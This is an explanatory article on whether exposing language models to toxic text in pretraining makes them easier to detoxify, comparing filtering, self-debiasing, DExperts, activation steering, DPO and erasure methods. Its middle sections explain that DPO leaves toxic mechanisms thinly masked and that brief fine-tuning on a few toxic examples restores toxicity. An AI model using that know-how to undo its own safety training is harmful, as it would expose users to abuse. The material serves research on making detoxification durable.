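# Whether exposure to toxic text in pretraining makes language models easier to detoxify later

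## Toxic text in training data and the case for keeping it

Large language models learn from text gathered mostly from the web, some of which is abusive. Developers commonly try to remove the abusive text before training. Some researchers now argue that removing it can backfire, because a model that has learned from toxic text may be easier to detoxify later than one that has not. Detoxification is any change to a trained model, or to how it selects words, that makes its output less toxic. Experiments on whether early exposure helps have produced conflicting results.

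### Pretraining and post-training

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. After trillions of tokens, the result is a base model, which continues any text it receives in the same manner. It will extend the opening of a news report with more reporting, and it may well continue a quarrel from a comment section.

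Post-training is everything that comes after pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model trains on example conversations whose answers the developer approves of, using the same next-token method as pretraining. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of better and worse answers to the same request. It shifts the model's probabilities towards the better answer while keeping the model close to its starting point. Many developers add reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that pass some test.

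Pretraining is much larger than post-training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of building an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. The base models were pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained in two shorter stages on selected data. For the 32-billion-parameter version, these three stages took about 47 days, and post-training took about nine. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reused the Olmo 3 recipe, reports using 2.1 million SFT examples and 150,000 DPO pairs for post-training. A developer who leaves toxic text in the corpus is therefore relying on a much shorter phase to deal with what the model learned from it.

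### What counts as toxic

Most of this research takes its definition of toxicity from Perspective API, a free classifier that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, has offered since 2017. Jigsaw calls a comment toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. This definition concerns tone, so polite instructions for making poison are harmful but not toxic in this sense.

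The classifier returns a toxicity score from 0 to 1, and researchers usually call a text toxic if it scores 0.5 or higher. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) caution in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* that a higher score means only that the classifier is more certain the text is toxic, so a text that scores 0.7 need not be any worse than one that scores 0.5.

Perspective also makes systematic mistakes. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, reviewed 241 papers that use or study the classifier. They report that it too often flags African-American English and text by or about gay and transgender people, and that it misses hatred expressed without slurs. Jigsaw retrained it over the years without version numbers. When other researchers rescored one standard set of prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by a net 49%, so percentages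 from different years are only loosely comparable. Hartmann and colleagues also count 29 papers that filter pretraining data with Perspective and 61 that evaluate language models with it. If Perspective is used for both, the evaluation cannot show what the filter wrongly removed. Jigsaw will end the service on December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and after that nobody will be able to rerun the old measurements.

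### How filters find toxic text

Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Toxicity of the Commons*, sort toxicity filters into three types. The simplest is a word list. The makers of C4, a widely used cleaned web corpus, dropped every page that contained any entry from a public list of "bad words". This method is easy to apply but doesn't account for context. In a collection of historical newspapers, Arnett and colleagues found many instances of the word "bitch", all referring to dogs or other animals.

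URL lists, which block whole websites, were used to filter the FineWeb corpus and the training data for Meta's Llama 3. They work well against pornography but less well against abuse on otherwise ordinary sites.

Classifiers score the text itself. Small classifiers screened the Dolma corpus for hate speech and sexual content. The developers of the multilingual model *Apertus* (2025) ran toxicity classifiers in nine languages, but not on code, mathematics or two educational collections that they considered already clean. A classifier's errors are harder to spot than those of a word list. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) tested Perspective on 491 web pages labelled by experts. It caught 51% of the pages the experts called toxic, although some of those pages contained harms, such as misinformation, that Perspective was not designed to detect.

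Filters differ widely in how much text they remove. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, ran several filters over the same samples of web text. The word list behind C4 removed 4.2% of the sentences that named Western women, while Perspective removed 0.13%. They also surveyed 55 technical reports and found that the reports for ten models or model families, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, mention no filter for harmful text. For many widely used models, then, outsiders do not know how much toxic text was in the training data.

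### How much toxic text a web corpus holds

*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) started much of the discussion by measuring toxicity in the training corpus of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. The corpus contains about eight million web documents linked from the forum site Reddit. Perspective gave 4.3% of them, or roughly 340,000, a toxicity score of 0.5 or more. OpenAI had already excluded links from a list of offensive forums, but at least 40,000 documents in the corpus had also circulated on r/The_Donald, a forum that Reddit later quarantined. In an open imitation of the corpus, 2.1% of documents scored 0.5 or more.

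Later counts mostly fall in the same range. Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023), in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, replaced 4.14% of the samples in a corpus of 339 billion tokens when they filtered at a toxicity threshold of 0.5. Mendu and colleagues labelled three million web pages with a prompted GPT-4o model and found 4.1% of raw Common Crawl toxic, against 3.9% of FineWeb. However, their category extends beyond rudeness to pornography, drug markets and the promotion of self-harm. Hate and violence account for only 0.2% to 0.3% of pages in each corpus they examined.

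All such percentages depend heavily on the detector. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), an audit of public corpora, applied two methods to C4, and two of the studies above measured C4 as well:

| Detector | When a document counts as toxic | Share of C4 |
|---|---|---|
| Word list (*What's In My Big Data?*) | It contains a listed expression | 0.01% |
| Perspective API (Welbl and colleagues) | Its score is 0.5 or more | 0.6% |
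| Prompted GPT-4o (Mendu and colleagues) | It promotes harm of any of five kinds | 2.1% |
| Sentence classifier (*What's In My Big Data?*) | Any one sentence is toxic | 5.75% |

The lowest figure is low because C4's creators had already filtered it with a word list, so a second word list matches little of what remains. The highest figure comes from counting a long page as toxic even if only one sentence in it is. Experiments on toxicity often use C4 as the "clean" corpus, though it is clean only relative to the alternatives.

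### Whether a model can forget toxicity

Gehman and colleagues studied what could be done about a model that had already learned from such text. They pretrained GPT-2 further on about 150,000 documents that Perspective had rated non-toxic. Then they prompted it with the first halves of 100,000 sentences from the web, sampled 25 continuations of each, and counted how often at least one was toxic.

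Extra training on clean text made the model produce toxic text less often but did not stop it. The share of harmless openings that led to toxic output fell from 48% to 23%, and the share for toxic openings fell from 88% to 59%. Extra training on toxic documents instead raised the shares to 77% and 96%.

RealToxicityPrompts asks whether language models can ever fully "forget" toxic pretraining data, and offers two guesses about why GPT-2 had not. It may have memorised some of the toxic text, or toxic examples may leave a stronger mark than ordinary ones and so be harder to unlearn. The further training on clean text could also have been too small. It used about 2% as many documents as GPT-2's original corpus, and the test was demanding because a single toxic continuation in 25 counted as a failure. The experiment shows that a modest amount of clean text does not undo pretraining. It does not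 show that no other treatment would, or that a model trained without the toxic text would have been easier to work with.

They recommended choosing pretraining data more carefully. They also warned that filtering with Perspective could remove text by African American authors and make models worse at handling such text, and they suggested that hand-picked toxic documents might be useful as negative examples during text generation. Both sides of the later dispute can start from these points.

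### Two intuitions

The argument for filtering is that a model cannot repeat what was never in its training data. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, argue that later training and controlled generation cannot completely suppress a model's toxicity, whereas cleaning the dataset deals with the source. They rewrite toxic passages instead of deleting them. Welbl and colleagues confirmed that models trained on more strictly filtered text write less toxic text. But no filter catches everything, and a model can build an insult from individually harmless words. Users can also put abusive text in the prompt.

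The case against filtering rests on the idea that a model must be able to recognise toxic text to avoid producing it. Meta acted on this idea and explains in *Llama 2* (2023) that it left toxic text in the pretraining corpus to make the model more useful for tasks such as detecting hate speech, and to avoid accidentally erasing some demographic groups from the data. It also expected safety training to need fewer examples, and reports seeing this with less aggressively filtered models. The base models did no better than their rivals on toxicity tests, which Meta tentatively attributed to the lack of filtering. It told developers not to deploy them without further safety work. Meta's own classifier rated only about 0.2% of the documents as probably toxic, so if keeping them did make safety training easier, a very small share of the corpus was enough.

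*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) found that toxicity filtering made a model less likely to write toxic text but also worse at identifying it. A developer who looks only at the base model therefore has to trade less toxic output against better detection.

### The argument for exposure

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, object that hardly anyone uses a base model without post-training. They argue that learning to recognize toxicity in pretraining may do more for the post-trained model users see than starting from clean data. They build on earlier findings that alignment training bypasses the mechanisms that produce toxic output but leaves them in place. If the model will retain knowledge of toxicity anyway, they reason, that knowledge should be precise enough for a developer to locate and suppress. Their argument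 has four steps, and each could fail even if the others hold.

1. More exposure makes toxicity more separable inside the model. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, its activations, and many concepts correspond to a direction in the space of those numbers. There are more concepts than independent directions, so the directions overlap. Li and colleagues expect a rare concept to overlap more with unrelated ones, and expect the direction for toxicity to stand further apart as the model trains on more toxic text.

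2. Separability makes detoxification more effective. If toxicity has a direction nearly to itself, a developer can push the activations away from it and leave grammar and factual knowledge alone. If the direction overlaps with others, the same push damages them too. This does not follow automatically from the first step. An outside classifier may be able to read toxicity off the activations even where that information has little influence on which words the model produces. SFT and DPO, moreover, do not explicitly use such a direction at all.

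3. The gain outweighs the more toxic starting point. Suppose a filtered model starts with toxicity F and detoxification removes a fraction f of it, while an exposed model starts at a higher level E and loses a fraction e. Exposure pays only if E(1 − e) is smaller than F(1 − f). If the exposed model starts out a quarter more toxic and detoxification halves the toxicity of the filtered one, it has to remove more than 60% from the exposed one. The comparison is fair only if both models keep the same amount of general ability.

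4. The result carries over to real training pipelines. Li and colleagues added posts from the forum 4chan to the pretraining data of one-billion-parameter models, and toxicity after steering was lowest when the posts made up about a tenth of the data. Those models trained on at most 25.7 billion tokens, and Olmo 3's pretraining was more than 200 times as long. A tenth is also well above the few percent that most counts find in web corpora, so a developer who simply switches off the filter does not reproduce their experiment. They themselves advise developers to find the right amount by trial.

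## Detoxification methods that use what a model knows about toxic language

A detoxification method needs a way to tell toxic text from other text. Some methods use the base model itself, whose word probabilities or activations already differ between the two. Others use a second model, an outside classifier, or a set of labelled examples. Exposure to toxic text in pretraining should matter most for the first kind, because a model pretrained on filtered data may be worse at telling the two apart.

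### Self-diagnosis and self-debiasing

Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021), in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, tested whether language models can recognise toxic text without any training for the task. In a procedure they call self-diagnosis, they put a passage in quotation marks, added a question such as "Does the above text contain a threat?", and compared the model's probabilities for "Yes" and "No" as the next word. The model's estimate of the probability that the passage contains a threat is p(Yes) / (p(Yes) + p(No)). For toxicity, the question used a definition close to Perspective's.

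The test covered six attributes that Perspective scores, including toxicity, threats and profanity. For each attribute, it used 20,000 sentences generated by GPT-2 models: the 10,000 that Perspective rated most likely to have the attribute and the 10,000 it rated least likely. Accuracy grew with model size. The smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, did no better than chance on any attribute. The largest, with 1.5 billion, averaged 72.7%, and Google's T5 with 11 billion reached 87.3%. Accuracy would probably be lower on borderline text, since the test used only sentences with extreme scores.

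The T5 result fits poorly with the exposure argument, because Google pretrained T5 on C4, a corpus filtered with a word list. A model can evidently learn to recognise toxic text from what remains after such filtering, at least if the model is large. T5 had seven times as many parameters as the largest GPT-2, so the comparison can't separate the effect of model size from that of the corpus.

Self-debiasing uses this recognition to avoid toxic words. The model computes its next-word probabilities twice: once for the text as it stands, and once with an announcement in front of it, such as "The following text contains rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language". The announcement encourages toxic continuations, so a word that becomes more likely after it is suspect. For each word w, the method takes the difference

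Δ(w) = p(w | text) − p(w | announcement + text)

If Δ(w) is zero or positive, the method doesn't change the word's probability. If Δ(w) is negative, it multiplies the probability by e^(λΔ(w)), where λ sets the strength of the reduction. It then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1.

Suppose the text is "My neighbour is a complete", only three words can follow, and λ is 10:

| Next word | Ordinary probability | After the announcement | Δ | Multiplier | New probability |
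|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| stranger | 0.50 | 0.25 | +0.25 | 1 | 0.622 |
| mystery | 0.30 | 0.15 | +0.15 | 1 | 0.373 |
| idiot | 0.20 | 0.60 | −0.40 | 0.018 | 0.005 |

The probability of the insult falls almost to zero, while "stranger" and "mystery" keep their ratio of five to three. If the model only weakly associated the announcement with insults, "idiot" might rise only from 0.20 to 0.22. The multiplier would then be 0.82, and the insult would still have a probability of 0.17. A developer could raise λ to compensate, but this would also suppress harmless words that become slightly more likely after the announcement.

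Schick and colleagues ask the model for toxic text in order to avoid it because, they explain, models of the time handled negation poorly. Even for a human reader, a text introduced as "not racist" probably has something to do with racism, so directly telling the model to avoid racist text would distort its choice of every word.

On 1,225 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, self-debiasing reduced the largest GPT-2's share of toxic continuations from 61.1% to 45.7% with λ at 10, and to 29.5% with λ at 100. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 17.5 to 17.6 with λ at 10 and to 21.4 with λ at 100. Human raters judged continuations for a sample of 100 prompts with λ at 100. They called 19.7% of them toxic, compared with 39.0% without self-debiasing, and found them no less fluent.

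Later methods also correct a model using its own signals. *DSCD* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares layers instead of prompts. It strengthens the next-word probabilities computed from a "safety layer" and weakens those from a "toxic layer" of the same model. In *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026), the model keeps a list of warning signals, checks each word it generates and rewrites toxic output without an outside classifier.

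### DExperts and outside scorers

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, move the knowledge of toxicity out of the base model. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 on about 160,000 comments that human annotators had marked as toxic, and another on about 1.4 million non-toxic comments. They call the toxic copy the anti-expert and the other the expert. At each step, the base model and both copies compute logits, the raw scores that the softmax function turns into probabilities. The method then combines them:

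new probabilities = softmax(z + α(z⁺ − z⁻))

Here z is the logits of the base model, z⁺ those of the expert and z⁻ those of the anti-expert. The formula multiplies each word's original probability by (p⁺/p⁻)^α and then rescales. With α at 2, the value they used, if the anti-expert gives a word ten times the probability that the expert does, the word's original probability is divided by 100 before rescaling.

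Liu and colleagues sampled 25 continuations for each of 10,000 harmless prompts. GPT-2 Large produced at least one toxic continuation for 52% of the prompts, and DExperts cut this to 13%. Most of the benefit came from the anti-expert, the toxic copy. The non-toxic expert generating text alone still produced a toxic continuation for 46% of prompts. Correcting the base model with only the anti-expert lowered the share to 19%, though the text was less fluent and varied. The same pair of copies also cut the share from 51.5% to 11.1% on a version of GPT-3 that the researchers could reach only through OpenAI's API, so the method doesn't need access to the base model's activations.

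The method also requires few toxic examples, since about 650 comments were enough to bring toxicity down to roughly the level of the best earlier method. However, both copies started from GPT-2, which had already learned from toxic web text, so the experiment doesn't show whether 650 comments would make a good anti-expert out of a model pretrained on filtered text. It does show that the model that learns from toxic text need not be the one that answers users. The protection lasts only while the models run together, since anyone who runs the base model alone gets its original behaviour.

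Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, use an outside scorer instead of extra language models. Their method, TIDE, adjusts the prompt's embeddings (the vectors that represent its tokens). It adds small random changes to the embeddings, generates a continuation for each variant and has a scorer such as Perspective rate the results. It uses the differences in score to estimate which direction lowers toxicity, takes a small step that way and repeats, usually fewer than four times, until the toxicity score falls below 0.5. They report that TIDE achieved the best balance of toxicity and fluency in most of their settings. However, it requires several extra generations per prompt, and the scorer's mistakes can affect its results.

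### Inference-time intervention

Inference-time intervention (ITI) relies on the base model's activations. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, developed it to make models more truthful. Kenneth Li, the first author, later applied it to toxicity in the experiments with 4chan posts. The method works on attention heads, the parts of each layer that gather information from earlier tokens. It has four steps:

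1. Run the model on labelled texts, such as true and false answers, and record the output of every attention head at the last token.
2. Fit a separate linear probe to each head. The probe estimates the probability of a true answer as sigmoid(θ · a), where a is the head's output and θ the direction the probe has learned.
3. Keep the K heads whose probes are most accurate on held-out texts. In LLaMA-7B, an early Meta model, the best head reached 83.3%, while many others stayed near chance.
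4. While the model generates text, shift the output of each chosen head in the desired direction at every token.

If x is the vector of activations that runs through the model, the altered attention step is

x_next = x + Σₕ Qₕ(aₕ + α σₕ θₕ)

The matrix Qₕ maps the output of head h back into the main vector, σₕ is the standard deviation of that head's activations along the chosen direction, and α sets the strength of the shift. For heads outside the chosen set, θₕ is zero. For detoxification, the labels are toxic and non-toxic, and the shift points away from toxicity. The 4chan experiments used 30 heads and set α to 4, 8 and 12.

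Li, Patel and colleagues tried two main choices of direction. One is the probe's θ, the direction that best separates true from false answers. The other runs from the average activation for false answers to the average for true ones. The unaltered model scored 30.5% on a combined measure of truthful and informative answers, compared with 34.8% using the probe direction and 42.3% using the mean difference. The direction that best separated the answers was therefore less effective for steering, which weakens the inference from separability to easier detoxification. But the mean-difference shift disturbed the model more, raising cross-entropy loss on ordinary text from 2.16 to 2.41, compared with 2.21 for the probe direction.

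Increasing the strength α produces more of the wanted behaviour but can make the output worse in other ways. Answers first become more truthful, but beyond a certain point the model answers "I have no comment", which is never false but doesn't help the user, and the combined score drops again. Detoxification carries the same risk, since a vague or broken sentence can have a very low toxicity score. Cross-entropy loss helps to detect the damage, as does the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the next-word probabilities have moved from the original ones.

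If exposure reduces the overlap between toxicity and other concepts, a developer can raise α further before it degrades ordinary text. Better steering methods can also improve this trade-off. In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026) compute the steering strength from the current activations, because a fixed α steers some inputs too much and others too little. *GAPS* (2026) adds gates that control where steering applies, and tests them on toxicity. On the four-billion-parameter Gemma-3, gated steering preserved much more accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, than ungated steering at the same level of toxicity. On a smaller Qwen-3 model, all the methods did about equally well on MMLU over most of the range. A gate that leaves harmless text alone reduces the harm an overlapping direction can do, so it also reduces some of the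 advantage of exposure. But a gate that uses the base model's activations still depends on what they encode about toxicity.

### What DPO does to toxic knowledge

How DPO uses the model's knowledge is harder to see. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked for it inside GPT-2 medium. Besides its attention heads, each layer of this model has a block of 4,096 neurons. Every neuron i has a key vector kᵢ and a value vector vᵢ, and the block computes

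output = Σᵢ f(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

The function f stays near zero unless the activations x point in roughly the same direction as the key. When they do, the neuron adds its value vector to the activations, which makes some words more likely and others less likely.

Lee and colleagues trained a linear probe that distinguished toxic from non-toxic comments with 94% accuracy, then searched for value vectors that point in the same direction. Several of these vectors promote swear words, and others promote milder terms of contempt such as "arrogant" and "hypocritical". To check whether such directions affect output, they subtracted them from the last layer's activations while the model responded to 1,199 provocative prompts. Subtracting one value vector lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305, and subtracting the probe direction lowered it to 0.245. Perplexity rose slightly.

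They then trained the model with DPO on 24,576 pairs of continuations of Wikipedia sentences. Each pair had a non-toxic continuation and a toxic one, and the loss was

loss = −log sigmoid(β log P − β log N)

P is the probability of the non-toxic continuation under the model in training, divided by its probability under the original model. N is the same ratio for the toxic continuation. Training raises P relative to N, and β controls how closely the model stays to the original. Lee and colleagues drew on the base model's knowledge to produce the toxic continuations, using the probe to steer GPT-2 towards toxicity. A model pretrained on filtered data might have produced less instructive examples.

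DPO lowered the toxicity score to 0.208 but barely changed the toxic value vectors. The weights before and after training had cosine similarities above 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. Many small changes in earlier layers added up to an offset that moved the activations away from the keys of the toxic neurons, so those neurons fired less. Lee and colleagues confirmed this by amplifying the keys of seven toxic neurons in the trained model, which raised toxicity to 0.458, slightly above its level before DPO.

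In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024), Yang, Sondej, Lee and colleagues found that this explanation covers only a small part of the effect. In the four models they studied, including Llama-3.1-8B, giving only the toxic neurons their post-DPO activations reproduced between 2.5% and 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity. The rest came from small shifts across all the neurons, about half of which moved the activations away from the toxicity direction while the others moved them towards it. They concluded that DPO leaves harmful capabilities "merely thinly masked".

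They also built a substitute for DPO that needs no training. It reduces the activation of neurons that push towards toxicity by 1% and increases the activation of those that push against it by 1%. It edits roughly half of all neurons, choosing those most aligned with the toxicity direction. On Mistral-7B, DPO reduced the toxicity score from 0.507 to 0.191 and the edit reduced it to 0.125, although the edited model's text matched reference passages somewhat less well. With a cruder toxicity direction, calculated from the embeddings of five swear words and five friendly words, the edit still reduced the score to 0.239. Even a model trained on filtered text has probably learned what a few common swear words mean, so this kind of steering may need little exposure to toxic text.

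### From bypassing to the case for exposure

The finding that DPO bypasses toxic knowledge without removing it was a major inspiration for the case for exposure to toxic text. Li and colleagues hope that strengthening this knowledge in pretraining will also make a model better at recognising its own toxic output.

The evidence from DPO doesn't establish that exposure to toxic text in pretraining makes a model easier to detoxify. Lee and colleagues examined only a model that had already learned from toxic text, so they didn't test whether filtering the corpus leaves less toxicity to remove, as developers who filter hope. Their evidence also gives a reason to filter. If detoxification works by bypassing toxic neurons, further training or tampering can undo it, and a model that knows more about toxicity has more toxic behavior to return to.

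Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, try to remove a model's knowledge of toxic language. Their method, REPO, uses pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations, as DPO does. A small classifier learns to predict from each token's activations whether the continuation is toxic, while the language model learns to make the two kinds indistinguishable. A second term in the loss keeps the model's predictions on non-toxic text close to the original. REPO thus aims to remove the separability between toxic and non-toxic text that proponents of exposure want to increase.

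The method made toxicity harder to restore. The table gives average toxicity scores on RealToxicityPrompts before treatment, after it, and after a brief round of further training on ten toxic examples:

| Model and method | Before | After treatment | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium, DPO | 0.513 | 0.224 | 0.357 |
| GPT-2 medium, REPO | 0.513 | 0.206 | 0.294 |
| Gemma-2B, DPO | 0.486 | 0.244 | 0.304 |
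| Gemma-2B, REPO | 0.486 | 0.215 | 0.257 |

Some toxicity came back even with REPO, so the erasure was incomplete. A developer who also wants the model to detect abuse has another reason to be cautious, because a model that no longer distinguishes toxic from non-toxic text internally should be worse at moderation.

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, compared two ways of choosing training pairs for DPO. Gemma-3-1B wrote five replies to each toxic comment, and they used either a probe on the model's activations or a separate classifier to select the least and most toxic replies as a pair. The probe was not fully independent of the classifier, which had supplied its training labels. The share of toxic replies fell from 23% to 14% with a single probe and to 11% with the classifier, a difference of three replies on 100 test prompts, and they ran each version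 only once. After training, newly fitted probes could still detect toxicity well in the model trained with the probe, but less well in the one trained with the classifier. The selection method may therefore affect how much usable knowledge of toxicity the model retains.

### What to expect from a filtered model

The methods fall into groups according to where their knowledge of toxicity comes from, and each group implies something different for a filtered model:

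| Method | Source of the knowledge | Likely effect of filtering the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Self-debiasing; an instruction to avoid toxic text | The base model's response to a description | Lower starting toxicity, but a weaker correction |
| ITI and similar steering | The base model's activations, read with labelled examples | Lower starting toxicity, but a less precise shift |
| DPO with pairs chosen by a probe | The base model's activations | Lower starting toxicity, but less reliable pairs |
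| DPO with pairs from outside | The training pairs | Lower starting toxicity; effect on new prompts uncertain |
| DExperts; TIDE | Other language models or a scorer | Lower starting toxicity; little loss of guidance |

The DExperts formula implies that exposing the base model to more toxic text brings no benefit, provided someone else has trained a good anti-expert. Suppose an unfiltered base model gives an insult odds of 1 to 4 against a harmless word, and a filtered one gives it 1 to 9. If the expert and anti-expert together divide both odds by 100, the results are 1 to 400 and 1 to 900, so the filtered model is still less likely to choose the insult over the harmless word.

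DPO with outside pairs behaves similarly on the pairs themselves. Its loss depends on P and N, which measure change from the original model. If two models reach the same ratio of P to N on a pair, the odds of the toxic continuation shrink by the same factor in both, so the model that started with lower odds ends with lower odds. On new prompts, the outcome depends on how well the training generalises. A model that already represents many kinds of abuse as one concept might generalise further, so exposure to toxic text could help DPO in this way, though the loss does not guarantee it.

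With self-debiasing and ITI, the correction depends on the base model. Filtering toxic text from pretraining can therefore lower both the starting toxicity and the share of it that the method removes, so either the filtered or the unfiltered model could end up less toxic. Schick and colleagues offer an early hint from a test of social bias. They applied self-debiasing to BERT, which was trained on Wikipedia and books, and to RoBERTa, which was also trained on web text that probably contained more bias. The test measures how often a model prefers the more stereotyped of two sentences, and an unbiased model would score 50%. RoBERTa improved from 65.5% to 58.8%, while the larger version of BERT improved from 59.7% to 56.4%. Schick and colleagues suspect that RoBERTa gained more because it had seen more biased text. But RoBERTa still ended up more biased than BERT, and the two models also differ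 in ways other than their exposure to biased text.

In their 4chan experiments, Li and colleagues mainly used prompting and inference-time intervention (ITI) to test whether exposure to toxic text makes a model easier to detoxify. Both methods draw on what the base model already knows, so they were the most likely to show a benefit from exposure.

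## How to measure whether a model is easy to detoxify

"Easier to detoxify" can refer to several quantities, and two models may rank differently depending on which one a researcher chooses.

### Five measures

Let T(s) be a model's toxicity after a treatment of strength s, where T(0) is its toxicity without treatment. The strength s would be the steering strength α in ITI and could be the number of training pairs in DPO. Let C(s) be the drop in capability the treatment causes, measured, for example, by the rise in cross-entropy loss on ordinary text. Let T′(s) be the treated model's toxicity after further training on other data.

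| Measure | Formula | Better if |
|---|---|---|
| Drop under a fixed treatment | T(0) − T(s), or the same as a share of T(0) | higher |
| Remaining toxicity | T(s) | lower |
| Lowest toxicity at capability cost c | the minimum of T(s) over all s with C(s) ≤ c | lower |
| Treatment needed to reach target t | the smallest s with T(s) ≤ t | lower |
| Durability | (T(0) − T′(s)) / (T(0) − T(s)) | higher |

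Suppose a treatment lowers model A's toxicity from 50 to 25 and model B's from 20 to 15. A responds more, losing half its toxicity while B loses a quarter. But B ends up less toxic, so a developer who could apply only this treatment should choose B.

The developer may also be able to treat A more strongly. The following figures, also invented, extend the example to higher strengths and add the capability cost:

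| Strength | Toxicity of A | Rise in A's loss | Toxicity of B | Rise in B's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 1 | 25 | 0.02 | 15 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 12 | 0.05 | 13 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.12 | 12 | 0.30 |

If the developer accepts a loss increase of up to 0.05, A can reach 12 and B only 15, so A is now the better choice. If the limit is 0.02, A reaches 25, and B is better even without treatment. The better choice also depends on the target, since B needs less treatment than A to get down to 15, but only A can get below 10 at any of these strengths.

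Suppose the developer treats both models up to the 0.05 limit, and a customer then fine-tunes them on harmless data. A's toxicity rises from 12 to 30 and B's from 15 to 19. A has kept 20 points of its 38-point reduction, a durability of 53%, while B has kept one point of its five-point reduction, or 20%. B is again the less toxic model, even though A's detoxification was more durable.

Li and colleagues base their case for exposure mainly on the trade-off between toxicity and capability, so the fairest test of it is the lowest toxicity reached for a given loss of capability. To test durability, Sepahvand and colleagues retrained their detoxified models not only on the ten toxic examples but also on 1,000 non-toxic ones, to see whether toxicity would return without any new toxic text. Applying the formula above to their results for GPT-2 medium after the ten toxic examples gives a durability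 of 54% for DPO and 71% for REPO. Some later studies instead measure how much less often a model refuses harmful requests after benign fine-tuning.

### What counts as the same treatment

A fixed treatment is hard to define because ITI scales α to each head's activations, so the same α produces a larger shift in a model whose activations vary more. Tallini, Basile and colleagues (2026) had a similar problem in *LocUS* when comparing variants of their own steering method, and they rescaled each variant so that the vectors it added had about the same total length as those of a standard method.

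Their results also show that a model can seem easy or hard to detoxify depending on the method used. They steered three chat models on prompts written to provoke toxic answers. ITI lowered toxicity by 57% in Mistral-7B but raised it by 38% in a DeepSeek model and by 10% in a Llama model. A mean-difference shift lowered toxicity by 75% to 82% in all three. Testing only ITI might therefore have led to the conclusion that the DeepSeek and Llama models were hard to detoxify.

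### Prompts and summary statistics

RealToxicityPrompts is the most common set of test prompts. Gehman and colleagues built it by drawing equal numbers of sentences from each quarter of Perspective's toxicity scale, and about 22,000 of its 100,000 prompts are themselves toxic. Toxic sentences are much rarer on the web, so results on these prompts don't indicate how often an ordinary user would encounter abuse.

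Researchers usually sample several continuations of each prompt and summarise their toxicity scores in one of three ways:

- Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among a prompt's continuations, averaged over all prompts.
- Probability of toxicity is the share of prompts with at least one continuation that scores 0.5 or more.
- Toxic fraction is the share of all continuations that score 0.5 or more.

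The first two measures depend on the number of continuations. If each continuation has an independent chance p of being toxic, the probability that at least one of n continuations is toxic is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With 25 continuations, halving p from 10% to 5% lowers this probability only from 93% to 72%. With three, the same change in the model lowers it from 27% to 14%, which appears to be a much larger improvement.

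The same detoxification method can look strong or weak depending on how it is tested. DExperts cut GPT-2 Large's probability of toxicity by three quarters in its original test, which used harmless prompts and 25 continuations per prompt. When Saglam and Kalogerias reran it on the 1,199 most challenging prompts, with three continuations each and very little randomness in word choice, the probability fell only from 64% to 56%.

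*ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) tests for subtler prejudice. It contains 274,186 statements that GPT-3 wrote about 13 minority groups, half of them toxic and half benign. About 98% contain no slurs or profanity. For some of the statements, a toxicity classifier steered GPT-3 toward wording that the classifier would mislabel. Researchers either ask a model to classify the statements, which measures how well it recognizes toxicity, or have it continue them, which measures its tendency to write toxic text.

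Results on ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts can conflict. In the 4chan experiment, when Li and colleagues steered both models to nearly the same loss, the exposed model was far less toxic than the other on ToxiGen but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts. They scored both sets of continuations with Perspective, which is poor at detecting the slur-free prejudice ToxiGen is meant to elicit. Hartvigsen and colleagues also show harmless sentences that toxicity classifiers rate as hateful, such as "child abuse is wrong, racism is wrong, sexism is wrong".

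### Measuring the capability cost

Cross-entropy loss measures how well a model predicts a text of n tokens:

loss = −(1/n) Σ log p(token | earlier tokens)

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a rise in loss of 0.25 increases perplexity by 28%. Both take little compute to measure because the model doesn't have to generate any text, but they can be misleading.

A detoxified model should be worse at predicting abuse, so if the test text includes some abuse, part of the rise in loss is a sign of success. Welbl and colleagues split their test documents by toxicity score and found that their strictest filter raised the loss by 7% on the least toxic documents and by 34% on the most toxic.

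Detoxification can also do serious damage that barely changes the loss. Welbl and colleagues show that if an output filter accepts every document with a probability of at least ε, it cannot raise the loss per token by more than −ln(ε)/n on a document of n tokens. For a document of 100 tokens and an ε of 1%, the limit is 0.046. A filter that rejected 99% of texts about female actors would therefore have little effect on the loss.

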